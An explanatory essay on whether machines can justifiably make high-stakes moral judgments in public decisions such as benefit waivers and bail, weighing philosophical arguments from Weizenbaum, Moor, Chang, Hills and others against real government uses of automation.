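# Can Machines Be Trusted with Moral Judgment in High-Stakes Public Decisions?

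## What is the dispute about?

Governments use software in many decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, whom a court detains before trial, which families a child-protection office investigates, and who may stay in a country. Such a decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect someone's liberty, income, family, health or right to stay. Philosophers, officials and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can ever justifiably make a high-stakes decision, and their disagreement is only partly about how often machines make mistakes. Some of these decisions seem to call for a moral judgment about the person. Critics hold that a machine cannot make that judgment, however good its track record, while defenders of automation think the track record is most of what matters.

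Much of the automation governments now use has little to do with that dispute. Services Australia, which pays Australian benefits, uses automation in about 600 processes, and around 95 per cent of its automated workflows follow fixed rules, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*.

### What governments automate

An automated decision is one about a person that takes effect without a human weighing the case. Decision support is a score, ranking, summary or recommendation given to a human who then decides. Official usage is looser. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development counts a decision as automated if there is "no substantial human involvement" in making it (New Zealand Gazette, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018*, 2026). The New Zealand Law Commission, in its current review of the whole field, calls both kinds automated decision-making.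 So a government that says it uses automated decision-making may mean only that an official sees a score.

The technology matters as much as the division of labour. With fixed rules, programmers write the conditions in advance (if X, then Y), and anyone who has the rules can trace how the system reached an answer. Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits service, uses such rules to renew payments such as Jobseeker Support when a claimant meets all the criteria. These decisions are fully automated, though Work and Income's *Automated decision-making* describes the practice as suited to repetitive tasks that "don't need discretion from our staff".

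A statistical score, by contrast, comes from software that finds which characteristics went with a given outcome in past cases and uses them to calculate a probability for a new one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, which support claimants until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, explains that the software estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and that high-risk requests go to an official, who approves or declines them. The official doesn't see the score. To avoid prejudging the claimant, the official also isn't told whether a file came from the model or from a random control group mixed in. By the department's own figures for 2024/25, the model identified fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection.

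The department states that the model makes no automated decisions. Yet the same record compares waiting times for flagged claimants and for people whose requests are approved automatically, so some claimants seem to get a favourable answer without an official weighing their case. One service can have officials decide some cases and approve others automatically, and a claimant may have no way of telling which happened in theirs.

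Language models are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, including reasons and verdicts. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer on 28 April 2026 that the tool had become operational (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He described it as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can override, what a system proposes. He said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence.

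However, a summary of 50 pages leaves most of them out, and choosing what to leave out means taking some view of what matters. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. After the launch, Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries the tool generated between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Some public service staff also use language models without permission. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, and some described council staff secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT.

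### An overpayment

The following case and the rule in it are invented. A benefits office pays a weekly allowance to a woman called Dunne, who must report anything she earns. For twelve weeks, while caring for her dying mother, she earned £240 a week from evening shifts and did not report it. The allowance falls by half of whatever a claimant earns above £100 a week, so the office overpaid her by £70 a week, or £840 in all. By law the office must recover an overpayment, but it may waive all or part of the debt where recovery would be unreasonable in the circumstances. Dunne's mother has since died, and Dunne has no savings. The office must decide whether to recover the £840.

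Some of the questions in Dunne's case are factual, such as what she earned and when. Payroll records will answer most of these, but they will not show whether she forgot to report her earnings because of her parent's illness or would have kept quiet anyway. Legally, the rule fixes the sum at £840 and lets the office waive it, but gives no formula for deciding what is "unreasonable". Deciding that raises the moral question of whether hardship or blamelessness should count in Dunne's favour, and how much. Two officials could agree on all the facts and on what the statute says and still disagree about this. One thinks it cruel to pursue a bereaved woman for a lapse she could hardly help. The other points out that she had money she was not entitled to, and that other people with dying parents reported their earnings on time.

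DeVita makes a similar division in bioethics in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* High-stakes decisions have a factual dimension, which is information about the situation, and a moral dimension, which concerns how people are treated and what they may be owed. The decision-maker has to bring the two together. For public officials, the law determines which moral considerations they may act on.

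The word "may" in Dunne's rule gives the office discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the case. A good official uses that freedom to exercise judgment, which means deciding what to do when no rule settles the case, by seeing what matters in it and how much. An official who tossed a coin over the £840 would be using discretion without judgment. Legislatures leave officials this discretion partly because they have to. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take from the theorists Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon the point that nobody can write instructions for every kind of case officials meet. The New Zealand ministry's standard likewise defines discretionary decisions as those that require "an exercise of judgment", but the ministry may still automate one if it first identifies the legal risks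 and then removes them, reduces them or has the responsible manager accept them.

A fixed-rule program would calculate Dunne's £840 debt and send the letter. The office could add a waiver rule, say for anyone with less than £500 in savings who has lost a parent in the past six months. But the people who wrote the rule would then have done the weighing in advance for everyone, and a claimant whose father died seven months ago would not qualify. A score based on past files could estimate how likely officials would be to waive the debt, but not whether the officials were right in those cases. A language model could read the whole file and recommend waiving half the debt, with reasons much like an official's. Because such a recommendation looks so much like judgment, language models have made an old argument more pressing.

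### The argument against automation

The argument depends on the difference between moral knowledge and moral understanding. Moral knowledge is knowing that an act is right or wrong. Moral understanding is grasping why, well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Suppose a trainee asks an experienced colleague about Dunne and hears that full recovery would be wrong. If the colleague is reliable, the trainee plausibly now knows this. Philosophers call it moral testimony when someone accepts a moral claim because another person says so. But the next file concerns a man who was nursing a dying neighbour and has £20,000 in the bank. Unlike his colleague, the trainee can't judge this case, because he never grasped which of Dunne's circumstances made full recovery wrong.

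Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some public decisions call for moral judgment, which calculation cannot replace.
2. Moral judgment requires moral understanding.
3. Machines cannot have moral understanding.
4. A high-stakes decision made without moral understanding is unjustified even when its content is right.

If all four are true, no machine can justifiably make high-stakes public decisions that call for moral judgment. This conclusion doesn't apply to the renewal of Jobseeker Support, provided that the criteria settle the matter. It does apply to Dunne's waiver, if £840 is enough to seriously harm someone in her position.

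The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher James Moor already disagreed in the 1970s about whether judgment differs in kind from calculation, as the first premise requires. DeVita gives a recent version of the next two steps. He thinks people facing a high-stakes decision draw on what he calls relational moral knowledge, by which he means moral experience and the dispositions it builds, not just knowing that something is wrong. People acquire it by living among others and learning from how they respond. A machine doesn't live this way, and DeVita finds it "hard to imagine" how one could acquire such knowledge. He grants that engineers may be able to fix invented facts and opaque reasoning, the usual complaints about language models, but his main objection doesn't depend on those faults.

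Without the fourth premise, someone could accept the other three and still let a machine decide about Dunne, arguing that it reliably reaches the answer a person with moral understanding would give. *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives one reason not to. It argues that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own any decision where a person's fundamental interests, above all life and liberty, are at stake. This is recognition respect, which we owe to someone simply as a person, whatever their merits. The paper's case does not depend on bias, inaccuracy or any other present defect of the technology. But a careless official can answer for a choice he never thought through, so anyone who uses this reason to support the fourth premise has to connect owning a decision with understanding it. The premise also counts against a human official who reaches the right answer about Dunne by working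 down a checklist he does not understand.

### The case for automation

Defenders of automation can begin from what Dunne is entitled to ask of the office. She can ask it to get cases like hers right most of the time, to treat anyone else in her position the same way, to give its reasons, and to provide a way to correct mistakes. Other people can check whether a procedure has these features, and none of them depends on what goes on inside the person or machine that runs it. On this view, these features are what justify a decision procedure, so a machine that has them to a higher degree than the office's staff has the better claim to decide.

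Dunne will never know whether her official was influenced by a parent's death last year or a backlog to clear by Friday. The office could test a system on a thousand old files before using it on hers. If the system then proved too harsh on carers, one correction would help every later carer. Defenders can also accept that waiving a debt is a moral matter. They can say that people exercise the moral judgment earlier, when they decide which factors count and how much. DeVita, who opposes the idea, reports such a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, who use the example of choosing who receives a donated kidney. In their proposal, surveys establish which features people regard as morally relevant, such as time on the waiting list. The designers remove whatever reflects bias and add top-down ethical rules, and the system applies the result to each patient.

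The theory of bureaucracy lends this view some support. Schmitz and Bryson recount the sociologist Max Weber's view that the ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". The public can trust an office to do what elected representatives decided because its staff do not each follow their own conscience. Schmitz and Bryson see well-designed AI as a continuation of this that can make an administration more transparent and even more legitimate, though they add in a shorter version of the paper that this is "by no means a given". They insist that humans must remain accountable and that the officials who use a system must be able to verify that it works. They also value the differences in moral disposition among individual officials, which a single system might reduce. They therefore do not claim that it makes no difference who or what decides.

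Ministers tend to make a simpler case. *Improving welfare system efficiency*, from the National Party, records what the minister responsible, Louise Upston, said when New Zealand's Parliament widened the use of automated benefit decisions. She cited efficiency and consistency, and said the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward. The ministry's standard requires much of what the defenders list. Staff must assess accuracy and reliability before they automate a decision, and must tell the person affected what the outcome is, who is accountable and how to appeal. Human reviewers must hear the appeal, with the power to correct the decision and to consider details that the automated process did not. A thoroughgoing defender of automation would have no objection in principle to a good enough machine hearing the appeal as well.

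Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to raise unlawful welfare debts, does not count against this position, because it failed the defenders' own test of reliability. The two sides disagree about a system that works, one that waives half of Dunne's debt for reasons she would accept and would do the same for anyone like her. Lawmakers have not settled what to do about either kind of system. Information Age's *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy* reports that the Australian government has been considering a common framework for automated decisions since the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended reform. In Britain, the Law Commission has called creating such a framework "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*.

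## Does judgment differ in kind from calculation?

The first premise claims that some public decisions, such as Dunne's waiver, call for moral judgment, and that no calculation, however good, can replace it. Most of the dispute is about the second claim.

Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, an early chatbot, at MIT in 1966 and was troubled that some users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Just Tech's short summary of the book describes its central distinction as between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which comes from judgment. In this account, judgment can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning each into a number.

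Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and might even reach "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes two further reasons from Weizenbaum's book. The first is that a computer's decision is a logical process with only one possible outcome, so "judgment" is the wrong word for it. The second is that nobody ought now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody now knows how to make them wise.

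These claims are hard to reconcile. "Always and necessarily" rules out every future machine, whereas the argument from wisdom would no longer apply if someone found a way to make a machine wise. The point about a single outcome is the weakest of the three. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same file could produce two different recommendations about Dunne, and nobody would think the randomness had turned calculation into judgment. An official who would reach the same verdict on Dunne every time is still judging. The remaining claim is about "bases", and Weizenbaum needs to explain what could be wrong with the basis of a correct decision.

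### Moor's reply

James Moor thought that evidence should settle most of this question. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he first asks whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, to decide is to pick an option, as people do when a magician asks them to take a card. In a broad sense, it includes working out what the options are and weighing them. Moor's example of the broad sense is A. L. Samuel's checkers program. A full search of the game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, so the program looks a few moves ahead and scores each resulting position by adding up weighted features of the board. It adjusts the weights as it plays, and it improved until it beat a champion. Moor doesn't think the program's lack of consciousness is a reason to deny that it makes decisions, since people make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about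 something else.

How well a computer decides is then an empirical question, and the right evidence depends on the kind of decision. Moor calls standards clear when anyone can classify the results as correct or incorrect. If a bettor keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. When standards are fuzzy, some results are hard to classify this way, and the justifications matter more. A colleague can check a professor's reasons for each grade, even though no one can count how many of the grades are "correct". Moor's computer example is MYCIN, a program that applied more than 200 rules to advise doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It could explain how it reached its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

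In Dunne's case, clear standards determine how much she earned, but the standard for waiving her debt is fuzzy. This weakens the defenders' suggestion that the office could test a system on a thousand old files. The test would show how often the system agreed with past officials, but their decisions can't be treated as the correct answers. By Moor's own criteria, someone would have to read the system's reasons to find out whether it was competent to waive debts.

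Moor then considers what Weizenbaum means by the "bases" of a computer's decisions. Weizenbaum regards computers as outsiders to human affairs, and Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from elsewhere may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community he visits, and a computer that never has an infection may decide very competently about infections. If "bases" means the computer's internal workings, people routinely judge one another competent while knowing almost nothing about each other's. If it means the justifications a computer could give, Weizenbaum hasn't shown that these must always be unacceptable. Moor thinks it at least conceivable that a computer would give outstanding ones, from detailed legal precedents to a superb theory of justice.

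This reply defeats the "always and necessarily" claim, but Moor's test has become harder to apply since 1979. MYCIN's explanations were good evidence of its competence because they displayed the rules that had produced its advice. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation, by producing likely text, so a paragraph about Dunne's bereavement may not have influenced the proposal to waive half the debt. Officials also invent reasons after the fact, but with a machine the office can at least rerun the file without the bereavement and see whether the recommendation changes. If the office only reads the reasons, it can learn whether they are good, but not whether the system will act on them in the next file.

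Moor was as wary of trusting computers too easily as of dogmatically doubting them. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20 per cent of the staff, when it had only worked out which fifth had the least seniority.

Even a competent computer may be the wrong one to decide, and Moor considers three rules that would restrict it. Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans make more competently, or that humans cannot override. He finds a counterexample to each. A medical computer might save many patients who would die if doctors who wanted to make the decisions did so. Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a small loss of competence. And if computers drove cars more safely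 than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over, there would be a good case for removing the override.

Moor concludes that people should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it where it serves their values better than the alternative. But he argues that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them, because we judge everything else by them, including the computers. He doesn't expect this to restrict computers much, since people rarely change their basic values.

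### The moral choice inside a threshold

Deborah Johnson, who has written on computer ethics for decades, disputes that conclusion in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She argues that people can't keep computers from choosing values, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decisions. A simple calculation about bail illustrates the difficulty.

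Suppose software estimates the probability, p, that a defendant will commit an offence if the court releases him before trial. The court can make two mistakes. It can detain someone who would have committed no offence (a false positive, with cost C_FP), or release someone who goes on to commit one (a false negative, with cost C_FN). Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of release is p × C_FN. Detention is the cheaper option when

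(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is about 0.91.

Suppose a hundred defendants each have a 0.3 risk of committing an offence if released. If the court treats a preventable offence as four times as bad as an unnecessary detention, it detains them all, including about 70 who would have committed no offence. If it treats them as equally bad, it releases them all, and about 30 commit an offence. The software's estimates are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate, and the arithmetic is mechanical. But the court must still decide how bad it is to spend months in a cell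 for an offence one would never have committed, compared with being the victim of an offence that detention would have prevented. That is a moral choice, and records of past offending can't settle it.

A programmer makes this choice even without stating it. Leaving the threshold at 0.5, a common default in software that sorts cases into two groups, treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Fitting the threshold to judges' past decisions adopts whatever ratio is implicit in those decisions. The formula also applies one ratio to everybody, although detention harms a single mother of small children more than it harms most people. And it treats wrongful detention as a harm that preventing enough crime can outweigh. Someone who thinks the state may never lock people up for what they might do would reject that.

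Moor can reply that the legislature should debate the ratio and fix it by statute, leaving the computer to do only the arithmetic. This is a fair answer for bail, and might even improve on a court where each judge applies a private, unstated ratio. It works less well for Dunne, because the considerations in her case have no agreed weights and the legislature left the weighing to the office. Moor's prohibition covers priorities among values as well as the values themselves. If weighing the considerations in Dunne's case counts as setting priorities, the prohibition applies to the very decisions in dispute and restricts computers far more than he expected. If only society's most general priorities count, it barely applies to waivers.

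### Written rules and learned cases

The legislature may have had no choice about leaving the weights open, because it may be that no finite set of rules captures what morality requires in every case. This thesis is called uncodifiability. John McDowell defended it in 1979, drawing on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. McDowell thought that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Take the six-month waiver rule for bereaved claimants. If the office extends the limit, the rule may then cover someone who seems not to need the waiver, such as a claimant whose estranged father died in the spring and left him a house.

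Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, holds that moral judgment always responds to the particular case and that general principles play no part in it. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, argued that people draw on tacit, intuitive knowledge that no list of instructions could reproduce.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2015, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out in premises. A machine could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable, because designers program machines with step-by-step instructions. Moral judgment is not codifiable, so machines cannot exercise it. Purves and his co-authors don't commit themselves on what judgment requires instead. It might be consciousness, or practical wisdom, or the ability to revise principles and verdicts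 until they fit together, and they think all of these are beyond a computer. They mean the argument to hold for every future machine, unlike complaints about faulty sensors or targeting. (They have a separate argument, that machines cannot act for the right reasons.)

They also concede that a machine might make fewer mistakes of other kinds, either about the facts or in carrying out a decision. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the field, and a machine with no moral judgment that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. The fact that moral judgment can't be codified is not, on its own, a reason to prefer the soldier.

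Philosophical Disquisitions argues that the premise about programming is the weak point. With machine learning, designers give the machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical method for generalising from them, rather than writing down moral principles for it to follow. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) similarly observes that one can replace the question "can I solve this problem?" with "can I learn how to solve it?", and connects this with Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes with experience and so couldn't be found in the young. Some developers have also turned away from codes. Claude's constitution, a document describing how the language model should behave, generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", as quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. This stated aim isn't evidence that Claude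 has judgment. But a system of this sort differs from the mechanically applied code that McDowell was attacking.

A trained model is still a finite program, a very long list of numbers with instructions for combining them, and a defender of uncodifiability might argue that the thesis therefore applies to it too. But the thesis would then have to rule out every finite process, including, on the usual scientific view, the human brain. Moor had already answered Dreyfus in much this way, arguing that behaviour that looks lawless at one level may be lawlike at another, of which the person is not aware. Uncodifiability is plausible as a claim about the codes people can write down and consult, but that claim counts against fixed-rule programs, not learning systems. A version broad enough to count against learning systems might also imply that people can't judge.

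Learning from past cases is still a difficulty if particularists are right, because a fact that favours a waiver in one case can count against it in the next. A system trained on the office's files might find that a death in the family goes with leniency, and then be lenient to a man who inherited a house from the relative who died. More files help only if they contain enough such reversals, and the rare ones are the hardest to collect. The files also reflect the habits of the staff who decided them. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that training on far more varied circumstances than one person ever meets could correct for an individual's narrow view, but warns that learning from particular cases may just reproduce the biases in them. If past staff were softer on articulate claimants, the system will probably learn that too. But a human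 trainee learns from the same staff, so on this point the difference between official and machine seems to be one of degree. The office could measure it by testing both on unusual files.

Uncodifiability also affects how officials apply the rules they do have. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, points out that laws depend on words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "proportionate". The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can be very restrictive or hardly restrictive at all, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, so following it takes a deep understanding of how a community uses the word "reasonable". Schieman treats it as an open, empirical question whether engineers can build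 a machine with that understanding.

Language models are better placed here than the machines Dreyfus had in mind, because developers train them on an enormous record of how people use words. A model might predict what most people would call "unreasonable" more accurately than the average official. But knowing how people use a word doesn't always settle the case, since the two officials who disagree about Dunne both know what "unreasonable" means.

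### Reckoning and caring

Brian Cantwell Smith's objection covers learning systems from the start. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he takes the maxim that reason is "nothing but reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, and uses "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations that a system receives as input. The logical programs of early AI did this, and so does deep learning, the technique behind today's image and language systems. Smith thinks deep learning does it much better because it keeps a great deal of fine detail that the early programs discarded when they sorted the world into ready-made categories.

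Smith thinks that exercising judgment means attending to the world itself and treating it as the authority. If he saw his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he would not believe his eyes. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had knocked the desk. Someone exercising judgment must also be willing to give up their categories when these don't do the situation justice. Smith compares this with the reason we leave children in the care of adults. After a catastrophe, a child might protest that it did everything it was told, but no list of instructions could have contained everything that mattered. Finally, Smith says a system with judgment must have something at stake and must "give a damn" about what it is thinking about, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland.

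Parts of this describe behaviour that an office can test. If a misplaced decimal point in the payroll file showed Dunne earning £24,000 a week, a good official would suspect an error, and a simple software check could flag it too. The office could plant stranger errors that no one wrote a check for and see whether a language model notices them.

The role of caring is less clear. It may matter because of what it leads officials to do. Someone who cares about Dunne might ring her employer, or notice from the file that she stopped opening her post in the month her mother went into hospital. If that is why caring matters, Moor's question applies again, and the office can ask how often, if at all, a system that doesn't care picks up what a caring official would. Or caring may be part of judgment itself, so that a verdict reached without it isn't judgment, however good it is. Smith seems to mean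 this. His distinction is then a real difference in kind, but the office can reasonably ask why it needs judgment in this sense if reckoning would treat claimants as well or better. To answer, Smith's side would have to show that a correct decision can still wrong Dunne, as the fourth premise asserts.

Smith's standard is also very hard for people to meet. An official on her fortieth file of the day may care about little except finishing. Smith can say that the official is at least capable of caring and that we can blame her when she doesn't, but that capability does little to help a claimant whose file she skimmed.

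### When neither option is better

Some critics think the difference lies in the decisions themselves. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (Innerarity, 2023) argues that machines are limited by what they are able to do, not by moral prohibition. Much of the case rests on describing AI as "if… then" logic that reduces the world to binary categories, which fits a benefit-renewal program better than a language model. But Innerarity also observes that politics begins when everyone has gathered all the information, consulted all the experts and used all the techniques, and it is still not clear what to do. More data or a better model would not help at that point.

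Ruth Chang, who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, has a theory of why this happens. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that we can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, her example was chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream.

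Such options do not seem to be exactly equal in merit. If recovering Dunne's debt and waiving it were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, so knocking £1 off the debt would decide the matter in favour of recovery. Nobody who was torn about £840 would find that £839 decided it. A sceptic can reply that the official is merely unsure which option is better, or that "better" is too vague a word to rank them. Chang argues that hard choices differ from both cases. Under uncertainty or vagueness, it is always permissible, as far as the options themselves go, to pick one arbitrarily, even by tossing a coin, but in a hard choice it never is. Most people would object if they heard that the office had tossed a coin over Dunne, which fits her view, though the sceptic may think a coin toss would be just as insulting if the official were only uncertain.

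Chang objects that the designers of present AI assume one option must be better than, worse than, or equal to the other. A system built that way will force a ranking where there is none. *The Parity Model, from Oxford's Faculty of Law*, describes her project to build systems that recognise hard choices and pass them to people. In recruitment, for instance, the system would stop when two candidates were on a par, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. Its answer would also shape how the system handled later cases. The one-year project uses simplified "toy" models, so it hasn't shown that a machine can recognise hard choices in real cases.

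According to Cherwell, Chang thinks people settle a hard choice by committing to one option. Someone who commits to being a philosopher rather than a lawyer gains a reason to be a philosopher that she didn't have before, and no machine can create that reason for her. Even a flawless machine cannot replace her commitment with calculation, because before she commits there is no right answer for it to find.

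Chang thinks it unfortunate to insist that technology should only ever aid human decisions, partly because no government could enforce this worldwide and partly because machines already make many of them. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* draws on her argument to claim that what we should delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. Its example is whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. By this criterion, detaining a defendant whose risk is 0.95 might be an easy decision despite its grave consequences, and awarding a small discretionary grant could be a hard one.

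But commitment is more troubling in a benefits office than in a career. A person who commits to philosophy shapes her own life, while an official who commits to leniency decides what happens to Dunne, and a colleague may have committed to firmness. Claimants could fairly object that their debts depend on which official handles the file. If a public choice needs a commitment, it should come from a body that can make one for everybody, such as the legislature, or the office through a published policy. Once that body decides that bereaved carers come before strict recovery, a machine could apply the decision to many files without committing to anything.

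This gives the first premise a narrower scope than Weizenbaum wanted. People have to make the commitment, but they only have to make it again when a file raises a conflict that the policy's writers didn't foresee. If McDowell is right about codes, such files will keep arriving, and a machine that decided waivers would have to recognise them and leave the decision to a person.

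## Are machines shut out of some moral knowledge?

Sending the unforeseen files to a person makes sense only if a person can see something in them that a machine would miss. Critics of automation think that seeing it takes moral understanding. Their second premise is that moral judgment requires such understanding, and their third is that machines cannot have it.

People defend the premise about machines in different ways. Some think moral knowledge comes from living among others and being changed by them, while others think it requires feelings such as pain, guilt or empathy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A machine might meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, a robot that grew up among people would have social experience but might still feel nothing.

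### What understanding consists of

A detailed account of moral understanding comes from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*. To understand why a moral claim p is true, a person must judge that p and that some fact q is the reason for it, and must have six abilities. In Dunne's case, let p be that the office would be wrong to recover the whole £840. Let q be that she failed to report her earnings because she was nursing her dying mother, and has nothing to repay the debt with. The abilities are:

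1. to follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. to explain why p in one's own words;
3. to conclude that p, or that probably p, from the information that q;
4. to draw the right conclusion, p′, from the facts of a similar case, q′;
5. given p, to identify q as the reason;
6. given p′, to identify q′ as the reason.

The trainee who asked a colleague about Dunne might manage the first two, but he fails at the fourth when he reaches the file of the man who was nursing a neighbour.

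Hills uses these abilities to explain why testimony can pass on moral knowledge without understanding. A colleague can tell the trainee the reason, but the trainee has to acquire the abilities through practice, as with riding a bicycle. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge correctly in new circumstances. She also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him he should does the right thing but relies on another person's grasp of the reasons.

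If judgment means seeing what matters in a case and how much, the second premise is close to true by definition. An official who waives a debt because a colleague told her to hasn't judged the case. But it doesn't follow that everyone should always rely on their own judgment, and Hills doesn't claim this. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Hills accepts that some people do better to follow a reliable adviser. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

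Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that understanding is nothing more than knowledge. Hills describes Eleanor, who learns from her friend Mary that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, but who has no idea what to think about fish or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Sliwa replies that Eleanor just knows less than Mary, who has read a lot about how farmers keep and slaughter animals, and that with enough further knowledge, some of which Mary could pass on, Eleanor would understand too. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also disagrees with Hills, arguing that testimony can produce understanding when the hearer cooperates with the speaker and doesn't merely defer.

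Sliwa also thinks Hills's abilities depend too much on reasoning. She imagines Julie, who reliably does the right thing because she notices what matters, but when pressed can say only that "it's just the right thing to do". Sliwa credits Julie with deep moral understanding, and this seems right. Still, Julie would make a poor benefits official, because Dunne needs reasons she can challenge. The office may have to require Hills's abilities even if moral understanding doesn't consist of them.

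Hills's list of six abilities doesn't include having a body, a childhood or feelings. According to Sliwa, Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that together they may be sufficient, provided the claim is true and the reason is the right one. So a machine that had all six would seem to qualify, and testers can find out how far current models do. A critic could object that a machine doesn't *judge* that p, because it doesn't judge anything. Sliwa's account allows a similar objection, since she treats knowledge as a mental state to which the knower has first-personal access. But these objections would also imply that a machine doesn't know how many hours Dunne worked, and nobody thinks this disqualifies payroll software from reporting them. Critics need a reason why machines can't have moral knowledge in particular.

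### Growing up among people

DeVita looks for that reason in how people acquire relational moral knowledge. He thinks high-stakes decisions require this knowledge and that machines cannot have it because they do not live among other people. He compares it to a person's practical sense of how the view will change as they move, which nobody learns as a list of facts. DeVita draws on a 2020 chapter by Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor for the claim that moral knowledge depends on having a body and a place in a social world.

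DeVita means this to hold for machines in principle, but his argument doesn't show that it does. Engineers can give a machine a body, place it among people for years and let their reactions change how it behaves. If that doesn't count as experience because the machine feels nothing, then his argument depends on feeling, and social history is only the way people happen to acquire it.

In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Martin Peterson grants that AI can produce the same decisions as people but says that "the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways". If a history matters because of the dispositions it produces, a different history that produced the same dispositions would do as well. Language models, for example, learned language from text rather than by living among speakers as children do, and their grammar is no worse as a result.

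DeVita takes much of his account of moral learning from Peter Railton, who is more hopeful about machines. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how an artificial system might acquire "a robust, reliable capacity to detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features" of a situation. He starts with infants. In their first weeks they begin to pick out speech from other noise and to expect certain sounds to follow others. By nine months they can tell what people are trying to do from how they behave. Three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it unfair or needlessly harmful.

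Railton thinks much of this learning works by prediction. An infant expects something, notices when it doesn't happen, and improves its picture of the people around it. To predict them well, it has to represent what they want and believe, including where their wants and beliefs differ from its own. Much of this happens while the infant can do little except watch. Artificial networks already learn the structure of a language by building predictive models of large bodies of text, without anyone programming in the grammar. Railton asks whether similar general-purpose learning could pick out the ethically relevant structure of human interactions.

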